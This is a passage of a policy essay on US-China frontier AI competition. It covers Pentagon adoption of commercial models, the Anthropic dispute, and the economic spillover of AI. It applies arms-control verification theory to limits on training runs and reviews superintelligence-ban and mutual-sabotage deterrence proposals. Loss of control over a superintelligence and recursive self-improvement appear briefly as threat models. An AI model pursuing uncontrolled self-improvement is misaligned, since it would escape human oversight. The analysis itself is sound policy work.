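The American armed forces buy general-purpose models from commercial companies. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department and national security agencies reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In December 2025 the Pentagon also opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use several companies' models. A senior official said in September 2026 that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The portal has about half a million "power users", a figure that better indicates how many people rely on it (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a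 million 'power users'*, 2026).

Claude's use came closest to combat in the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. According to TecnoAndroid's *Pentagono abbandona Claude*, the military used Maven to plan strikes and choose targets in Iran, and relied on Claude to gather and analyse data about the operation.

By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over what the military could do with the model. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently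 blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another, which still lets the department remove the company's products from its systems.

OpenAI's own Pentagon contracts contain similar limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to a company statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept such terms from one company after rejecting them from another.

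The dispute became an accidental test of how much the armed forces depended on one company's model. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched months earlier. But according to TecnoAndroid's account, published after the move was complete, Maven caused the whole transition to run about a month over its six-month schedule. Either way, the Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded model in about seven months because other American companies could offer substitutes. It benefited from having a national industry at the frontier, but didn't need any particular company.

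Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single supplier, because that supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave American troops worse off. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". In November 2026 his office became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes him as saying its mission was to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain".

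The new name may not mean that the office has plans for superintelligence in the usual sense, because President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanley's remarks are more revealing, because they show that the official who oversees the Pentagon's use of these models sees military rivalry as a reason to keep racing at the frontier.

We know less about how much the models have helped. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said an AI agent had cut one Army cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These are his team's own figures for jobs it chose to automate. Saving that much staff time is useful, but it doesn't show that the models help win battles.

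The Chinese armed forces disclose far less, so outsiders rely heavily on procurement notices. Reuters (2025), in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, reported finding a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that used DeepSeek's technology to carry out support tasks autonomously. Tenders show what an army hopes to buy, so they are better evidence of interest than of capability.

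DeepSeek's models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download and run them, including a Chinese military unit, without the company's agreement. The same is true of American open-weight models. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama model, whose licence prohibited military use. Anthropic could at least argue with the Pentagon about permitted uses, but Meta had no practical way to enforce its terms in China.

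### What commercial success pays for

An AI model can strengthen a country's military without any soldier using it, by making the country richer. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield explained the mechanism in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). Trade lets a country produce more with the same workers and capital, and its government can then move some of those resources into the armed forces. Its trading partner can do the same, which makes the country less secure if the partner is a rival and more secure if the partner is an ally. Gowa and Mansfield predicted that states would trade more freely with their allies, and found this pattern in data covering 80 years from 1905. The effect was stronger in periods when two great powers dominated the world.

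If this is right, a ban on military uses of AI would not make the commercial race harmless. A Chinese company that used AI to make factories more efficient would add to the resources Beijing could spend on missiles. However, Gowa and Mansfield's evidence is about whom states trade with, not how much military power a given economic gain will produce. That depends on how much of the gain a government can tax, how much it wants to spend on weapons, and how long it has to wait for them.

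Commercial success also pays for the next generation of models. Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, increased its revenue from $4.59 billion in all of 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. About half of the nine-month total came in the third quarter.

Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue for that period, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. It needs this capacity both to serve customers and to train new models. As long as sales keep growing, a company can keep adding computing power to train frontier systems.

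Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If so, customers, not investors, had covered nearly all of the company's costs.

This may not continue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to short-term purchases of computing power. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it is counting on much more growth or a lot of outside money. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, in The Straits Times, reports that investors had begun to doubt that AI spending would pay off fast enough.

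The largest technology companies are making a similar bet. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a total of about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Data centres built to meet commercial demand also give a country more capacity for frontier training, whether or not its government has decided to race.

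Frontier developers earn far less from military customers than from commercial ones. Each of the 2025 military contracts had a ceiling of $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer, and Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. If both governments stopped buying frontier models for their armed forces, the developers would have nearly as much money to build new ones. A slump in sales to businesses would probably slow frontier competition more than any agreement about weapons.

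Companies face a similar spillover. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company may sincerely want a slower race, but its commercial position gives it a strong reason not to slow down first.

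### The case for a small spillover

So far, AI has raised its sellers' revenues more than its buyers' profits. The consulting firm McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit remained at 37%. Among American firms of all kinds, the share telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is slow compared with the change in what models can do. The gains Gowa and Mansfield worried about are therefore mostly still to come.

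The Pentagon has the same difficulty. One American official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Giving the AI better access to the official's files would have helped more than using a more capable model.

Putting AI to use is also expensive. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on its War Data Platform. That order is worth slightly more than the combined ceilings of the four model contracts signed a year earlier.

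The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the best-developed argument that adoption matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that when a technology can spread through a whole economy, as electricity and computers did, the advantage goes to the country that spreads it most widely. Most accounts of great-power competition focus instead on which country invents the most important products and captures the profits. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, by Ding's account, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who brought new machine tools into many industries.

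Ding and Allan Dafoe extended this argument to armies in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their example. It affected nearly everything armed forces did, but only after a long delay, and it favoured those that could draw on a strong civilian industry. If AI follows the same course, a government that wants military power should worry more about training and procurement than about owning the newest model.

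Faster adoption could outweigh a lead at the frontier. Suppose the United States gets each generation of models five months before China but takes three years to adopt it in its armed forces, while China takes two. Chinese forces would then be using each generation seven months before American forces. In that position, the United States could gain far more by cutting a year off its adoption time than by racing to extend its lead at the frontier.

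Even if Ding is right, states could compete fiercely over AI adoption in the near term. But they could do much of that with models they already have, so they would give up less by showing restraint at the frontier.

There are two reasons to doubt that Ding's distinction between inventing and spreading a technology matters as much for AI. The first is that access can spread quickly. Electricity spread slowly partly because owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas an army can give staff a chatbot almost at once. GenAI.mil went from launch to two million weekly users in about nine months. Reorganising work around a new tool is harder than giving people access to it, though, and may take as long as it ever did. The second and more serious reason is that future agents may need little human help to connect systems, clean up data and train staff. If so, the speed of adoption will depend on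 who has the best agents, and the distinction will matter much less.

Many military systems have no use for a frontier model. A drone that must recognise a vehicle after losing its radio link needs a small, fast program that can run on board. Missile guidance and sonar also depend on specialised software and data. Project Maven, which grew into today's Maven system, began in 2017 by using image recognition to sort through drone footage, years before chatbots worked well. A frontier model might help engineers write such software faster, but a somewhat older model can provide much of this indirect benefit.

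Finally, rivals catch up. Haigh of the NCSC cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in 2025 that the average lag in general ability was about three months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so these figures are also some evidence of the gap between the countries. The estimates depend on test scores, and a model can do better on tests than in unfamiliar work. Still, a government that expects a lead of years is probably mistaken.

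Frontier AI still gives the leader some military and commercial advantage when rivals are only a few months behind. If the leader keeps improving its models, it stays a few months ahead indefinitely, and the value of that lead depends on how quickly people can put a new model to use.

### Which fields gain most from the newest models

In weapons, logistics and most of the civilian economy, the spillover looks small for now. Users in these fields take years to absorb a new technology, and they are far from making full use of the models they already have. A state that limited its most advanced development work would lose little in these fields if it could keep adapting existing models and spreading their use.

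Intelligence analysis and military planning fall in between. A better model can find more in the same documents, and staff who already use AI can switch to it fairly quickly. But access to secret data and the ability to check the results matter at least as much. A state whose models are a few months behind but whose systems are well connected might do better than a leading state whose analysts cannot get the newest model onto their network.

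Cyber operations are different because a new model can be useful within days. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. An intelligence agency with a five-month lead could enter networks during that time and might keep its access after a rival obtained a similar model. Governments would find such a lead hard to give up. It would be worth less if defenders used the same months to repair their systems. It would also be worth less against well-defended targets, though there is still little evidence about these.

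AI research itself could produce the largest spillover, because developers can put a new model to work on its successor without waiting for customers or generals to adopt it. AISI saw the Astra models attack Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AI researchers also do. If each model substantially speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow. Slow adoption would then be much less reassuring, since the leader could fall behind in using its models and still pull further ahead in building them. The lag figures do not show that this has happened yet.

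## When rivals can restrict one use of a technology and leave the rest alone

Two governments that wanted to limit frontier AI development while competing over everything else would need a rule that covers only frontier development and a way to check that both sides were obeying it. States have tried this with many older technologies. They have limited warships without restricting merchant shipping, and inspected nuclear plants without learning much about tanks, but they have also negotiated for years over anti-satellite weapons without reaching any agreement.

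Nearly all technology is *dual use*, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes, so dual use explains little about such failures, though people often blame it. States have signed agreements restricting the military side of ships, aircraft, rockets and reactors, all of which are dual use. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that technologies are dual use in different ways, and that two properties largely determine how hard an agreement will be.

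### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would learn

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four criteria:

- *Physical properties*: a battleship has large guns and heavy armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a germ with both medical and military uses is too small to see.
- *Development*: the military version may need its own equipment and methods, or it may come off the same production line.
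- *Doctrine and deployment*: armed forces may keep or use the technology in ways that civilians never would, as when they bury missiles in silos.
- *Speed of conversion*: if a factory needs years to switch to military production, a rival has years to notice.

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection of it would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by *pervasiveness*, which is how many different jobs the technology does, and by *marginal cost*, because cheap technology tends to spread. They score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. For example, armies gave chemical weapons a narrow role, while the chemical industry supplies much of the civilian economy.

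An agreement needs more monitoring when the military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability). That monitoring does more damage when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and military (high integration), because inspectors learn about much more than the restricted use. Suppose two rivals banned armed drones but allowed unarmed ones. Many military drones look like civilian ones, so each side would want to inspect the other's commercial drone factories. Its inspectors might learn how to make better power systems, which would help their own industry. They might also learn how many drones of all kinds the other country could build in a war, and which factories to bomb to stop production. Inspecting a uranium plant carries less of this risk because inspectors mostly learn about uranium. With drones, a government could reasonably prefer no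 ban at all.

The two properties give four combinations:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often manage without them. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need inspections, but can usually tolerate them. Example: nuclear plants | The "dead zone": states need inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: satellites after 1970 |

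Vaynman and Volpe tested this on all 24 technologies they could identify that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760. Some changed character over time, so these gave 29 cases. Sixteen cases, including most conventional weapons, were easy to distinguish and widely used. States reached some kind of limit in many of them, and in eight they relied entirely on their own intelligence services to check it. Six cases were hard to distinguish but narrow in use. States reached agreements on three of these (nuclear, chemical and early biological technology) but not on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. They also reached agreements on both cases that were easy to distinguish and narrow in use, mature long-range rockets and early satellites.

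The dead zone contained cyber weapons, drones and motor vehicles, as well as biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology came under an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the convention still has no standing verification system. He thinks the nature of the technology made such a system harder to agree on, but he also blames ordinary politics, including disputes over trade secrets and export controls.

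The pattern fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and states probably never had a strong desire for a treaty on motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe also did the scoring themselves, using only two ratings, "high" and "low". They argue that, other things being equal, a technology in the dead zone leaves negotiators with few or no workable agreements, but they don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

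Whether rivals can restrict one use of a technology separately can also change over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger and still stood on well-known open pads, while the missiles had been moved into hardened silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart from a distance, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. The engineers had made these changes for their own reasons, but the changes removed an obstacle to the arms treaties of that decade.

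### Nuclear plants, satellites and warships

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example of an agreement on a technology with a narrow range of uses that were hard to tell apart. An enrichment plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and it looks much the same from outside either way. The treaty therefore allowed countries without nuclear weapons to run such plants, as long as they did not build a bomb and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). American officials had expected since 1955 that inspectors would need complete access to the plants.

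Countries accepted this access because it exposed so little else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal secrets from West Germany's nuclear industry, but they did not mention any danger to their other forces. They even thought inspections would give the Soviets less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

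If Vaynman and Volpe are right, Sullivan's point about the clear line between a power station and a bomb needs some adjustment. In their account, the two were hard to tell apart until a country was close to having a weapon. It helped that nuclear plants were separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors could check for weapons work without seeing much else.

However, the treaty is an awkward precedent for two rivals at the frontier. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons and wanted inspections mainly in other countries. They also pressed some of those countries hard to join, and neither Washington nor Beijing could put that kind of pressure on the other.

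The anti-satellite talks were between equals, and they failed three times, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, although both superpowers saw that an arms race in space could make war more likely. They had already agreed in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without inspections, because early satellites had few uses and American intelligence was confident it could recognise a bomb among them.

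That confidence did not last, because by the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach to disable it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans said it was a civilian vehicle but had trouble finding a way to prove it. Satellites had also become useful for tasks as different as shipping and precision bombing. A 1984 report to Congress concluded that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal enough about American space systems to create "an unacceptable risk".

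Soured relations, particularly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, are a simpler explanation for the failure of the space talks, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the same rivals reached agreements on other weapons. The talks had stalled before the invasion, and in June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting missiles. In 1987, while the last round of space talks was making no progress, they agreed on intrusive inspections for intermediate-range missiles. Still, much of the evidence consists of officials' stated reasons, and a government that dislikes a treaty will often find it convenient to call it unverifiable.

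The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 came much closer to giving two contests separate rules. The great naval powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the size and design of smaller warships. They left merchant shipping, one of the most widespread technologies of the time, unrestricted. The treaties also had no inspections, which could have revealed a good deal about vessels outside the agreement. Inspections weren't needed because warships had heavy guns, thick armour and advanced engines, and required specialised construction, so intelligence services could tell what a shipyard was building.

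Where spying from a distance is not enough, states have allowed inspections but limited them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. The 1987 missile treaty allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix also describes the inspection of Germany after the First World War, when the country could not set such limits. Germany gave Allied inspectors sweeping access to its industry only because it had lost the war, and even then they could not reliably separate military from commercial production. Many of the country's 7,000 or so factories could make both kinds of goods, and one firm managed to produce artillery under cover of railway work.

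### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is probably the clearest example of rivals limiting a shared harm while continuing an arms race. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world. It did not ban underground tests, so the signatories could keep developing new weapons.

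The three governments had originally wanted to ban all tests and had been trying to do so since 1958, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases. In April 1963 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the West had cut its demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven. Khrushchev had offered three. Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), called the difference important but not impossible to resolve. The two sides had also not agreed on how the inspections would work. The West wanted to settle this before the number, but the Soviets wanted to settle the number first.

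The dispute over the number of inspections may have been partly a misunderstanding. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets came away thinking Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had suggested eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. When Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962, he believed he was accepting an American offer.

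Daley argues that three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Better seismographs would not have settled which number was right. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a complete ban used the technical doubts. A country could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavern. This was difficult, but opponents talked as though a cheating country would have no problems doing it. In an interview for Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled a stranger argument from the military, that the Soviets might test their weapons behind the moon.

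The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on July 15, 1963. He thought inspections would help the West spy, and compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. The negotiators turned to a ban that needed no inspections because each side could detect open-air tests from abroad, and they finished it in ten days. The Americans also gave up a clause that would have allowed some peaceful explosions, which meant nobody would have to decide whether a particular explosion was peaceful.

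The yearly counts by Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, give these totals for the two superpowers:

| American and Soviet explosions | Atmospheric or underwater | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 436 | 134 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,177 |

The first row includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The average rose from 30 explosions a year before the treaty to about 41 afterwards. These averages make the later testing look slightly more intense than it was, because the early period included a pause of almost three years and the superpowers never again came near their 1962 total of 175. But the treaty did not end the arms race. The contained explosions that replaced open-air tests released very little fallout, although the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many underground tests leaked some radioactive material.

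To get the test ban treaty approved, Kennedy needed to let the arms race continue, because the people running the arms race were more willing to accept an agreement that didn't interfere with it. Kimball and Boese report that he won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month the three powers signed the treaty.

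Kimball and Boese think that by ending the most visible part of the arms race, the treaty also weakened public pressure for a complete test ban. Negotiators did not finish one until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The treaty also did not bind countries that had not signed it. Fedchenko counts 69 atmospheric tests by France and China after 1963.

The test ban is a hopeful precedent for AI, but it had an advantage that a frontier agreement would lack. Fallout depended on where the superpowers tested their bombs, so by testing underground they could avoid most of the shared risk and keep most of the military benefit, which is the spillover *g* in the earlier example. The danger of losing control of an AI system comes from the same abilities that make the system valuable, and there is no obvious way to develop those abilities without the danger. Developers might reduce the risk with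 better security and more careful testing, but those precautions would be much harder to observe from abroad than a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests.

### Why Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies, but in their conclusion they expect it to fall in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden deep in the code. To find that sign, inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. Because AI is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy, this access might also reveal a great deal about other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that international controls on military AI face insurmountable problems that will remain even after people better understand what AI can do.

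Vaynman and Volpe advise regulating behaviour rather than capability. Governments could agree on what no one may do with AI and watch for the effects, without asking to see each other's models. They acknowledge that a state could respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

For much of the near-term competition, that disadvantage seems tolerable. If one country's AI system shuts down another's hospitals, the victim will notice, though it may have trouble proving who did it. It can still retaliate or leave the agreement, and the threat of either may deter the next attack. Governments already accept this arrangement for many other hostile acts.

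That is poor advice for competition over frontier AI. If the violation is a loss of control over a superintelligence, people might be unable to respond after the first visible effect. A useful rule would have to apply while a developer was still building the system, but Vaynman and Volpe expect verification to fail at that stage.

The test ban suggests a middle course. It banned one activity in weapons development that others could detect from a distance, but did not limit the number or power of a country's warheads. A limit on the largest AI training runs would similarly restrict one thing developers do without restricting how they later use their models. The difficulty is whether others could detect a violation.

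### Frontier training on the same criteria

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast treats AI as a single technology, but in their own codebook they tell researchers to look for subsets of a technology that are easier to distinguish than the rest, and to check whether drawing the boundaries differently would change the scores. They did this for information technology, which they scored only as cyber weapons, and for nuclear technology, where they concentrated on making material for bombs. An AI agreement could likewise concentrate on frontier training, in which a developer runs thousands of advanced chips to produce a new model.

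Daley thinks frontier computing "sits uneasily between the cases" of biotechnology and missiles in silos. Like a silo, a large training cluster is a big physical installation. It needs a lot of power and cooling, and its chips come from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, much as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

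The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's six criteria to frontier training. The scores are not theirs, and several are open to argument.

| Criterion | Frontier training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | The sites are large and use a great deal of power, but they look the same whatever the model is for | High distinguishability by size, low by purpose |
| Development | Developers train a general model and adapt it to military or civilian work later | Low distinguishability by purpose |
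| Doctrine and deployment | Civilian and military users can share a data centre | Low distinguishability |
| Speed of conversion | An operator can switch chips from serving customers to training without altering the building | Low distinguishability |
| Pervasiveness | Few organisations do it, but their models go into many products | Low integration for the run, high for the model |
| Marginal cost | A run is very expensive, while a copy of the finished model costs almost nothing | Low integration for the run, high for the model |

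Frontier training has low distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe define it. A general model has no clear military or civilian purpose during training, so an inspector could not find one even with full access. A rule against training military models would therefore not work.

A rule that applied to every training run above a certain size would require inspectors to judge a run's size but not its purpose. The test ban likewise spared inspectors from judging purpose once the Americans dropped the exception for peaceful explosions. Daley considers a large run a reasonably visible industrial event that can leave evidence before the model is finished. Such a rule would be an improvement, but it would not solve the problem of conversion. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but they cannot easily show whether it is training a new model or answering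 questions from millions of customers. A developer might also divide a run among several sites or countries.

Integration is harder to score because it differs for the training run, the finished model and the data center. Training runs are rare and expensive, rather like uranium enrichment, and on that basis they belong with nuclear technology among the cases where states can tolerate inspections. The finished model has about as wide a range of uses as any technology could. A treaty could leave the model out, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover what people do with the electricity from a reactor.

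The main difficulty is the building, since inspectors may not be able to check the run without learning about the other work done there. How much they would learn depends partly on their inspection methods and partly on how developers arrange their data centres. If developers did their largest runs at separate sites, inspectors could visit those without seeing commercial or military work, much as missile silos allowed intelligence analysts to stop worrying about space launchers. Separate sites would be expensive, because companies save money by using the same chips for training and for customers. Developers would also have to convince a rival that they were not training anything large elsewhere. Still, this option suggests that governments could move frontier training out of the dead zone if they cared enough to do so.

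Some of Vaynman and Volpe's evidence points the other way. In their appendix, they give quick scores to semiconductors and high-performance computers, which frontier training needs, and rate both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They also note that states have never agreed to limit either technology. But they don't count this as evidence for their theory, because states had little to gain from such limits in the first place. If frontier AI threatens both rivals with a catastrophe, they have much more to gain now, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to overcome the same technical problems.

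The nuclear comparison has another weakness that inspections cannot fix. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can track the danger by accounting for these materials. The size of a training run has no such fixed relationship to the danger of the resulting model. Daley points out that better algorithms can let a developer achieve more with the same amount of computation. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computation to reason about a problem, without a new training run. Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term, but not permanently.

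Inspectors also have to detect violations early enough to stop them. A uranium plant needs time to make enough material for a bomb, so inspectors have some chance of raising the alarm before it does. If inspectors discover a forbidden AI training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent anything. They would need to detect the run while it was under way, and governments would need to have already agreed how to respond.

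Daley's case for monitoring also assumes that both governments want it. He has in mind a modest bargain in which each side warns the other about its largest runs and both go on developing AI. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to give such warnings. Vaynman and Volpe set aside what governments want, because their theory is about what technology permits.

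If frontier training is outside the dead zone today, it may not stay there. From 1957 to about 1970, satellites were few, expensive and easy to tell apart. The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty during that period, and it is still in force. When they negotiated over anti-satellite weapons in 1978, spacecraft had become more versatile and far more useful, and the two sides could no longer find a limit that either could check. Large training runs are still rare and expensive. If developers learn to get the same results from smaller and cheaper ones, the United States and China could lose their best chance at a verifiable limit before they agree that they want one.

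## Where proposals draw the line around the most capable systems

Anyone who wants to limit frontier AI has to decide which systems count as frontier. A threshold set too low would block ordinary business and much military work, and governments probably wouldn't sign, but with one set too high, someone could build a dangerous system without crossing it. The main proposals since early 2025 balance these risks very differently.

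### A ban on superintelligence and nothing else

The shortest proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Statement would not restrict any other AI, and it does not specify who would enforce the ban.

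This would separate the two contests neatly if officials could recognise a superintelligence before anyone built it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran into this difficulty when they drafted a treaty. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody can test for. Under their draft, if a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission, the other parties therefore assume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

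Any enforceable ban needs an observable stand-in of this kind, and the proposals differ mostly in which one they use.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build a superintelligence for its exclusive use, perhaps by corrupting a training run and, if that failed, by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

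The clearest trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement and so build their own successors. States could go on competing in chips, industry and defence as long as none made a bid for dominance. They would also try to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Each state's intelligence services and armed forces would enforce the limit, so the simplest version needs no treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that more stable versions would include verification.

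Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that nobody would know when to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that a government would rarely know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack by mistake. The three also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

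Several other critics focus on the trigger for sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists unclear red lines and poor visibility among the ways mutual sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines "unclear and unmonitorable". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is hard to follow.

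Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

Ambiguity probably deters attacks on power grids, which companies have no ordinary business reason to carry out. But frontier developers want to automate AI research, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most are planning for a recursion. A company might hand over a quarter of its research to AI, then half, then nine tenths. Each step would help it sell better products, and none would look much like a bid to dominate the world. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar "salami-slicing"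 tactic, in which a state enlarges its data centres and training runs so gradually that its rival never sees a good moment to intervene.

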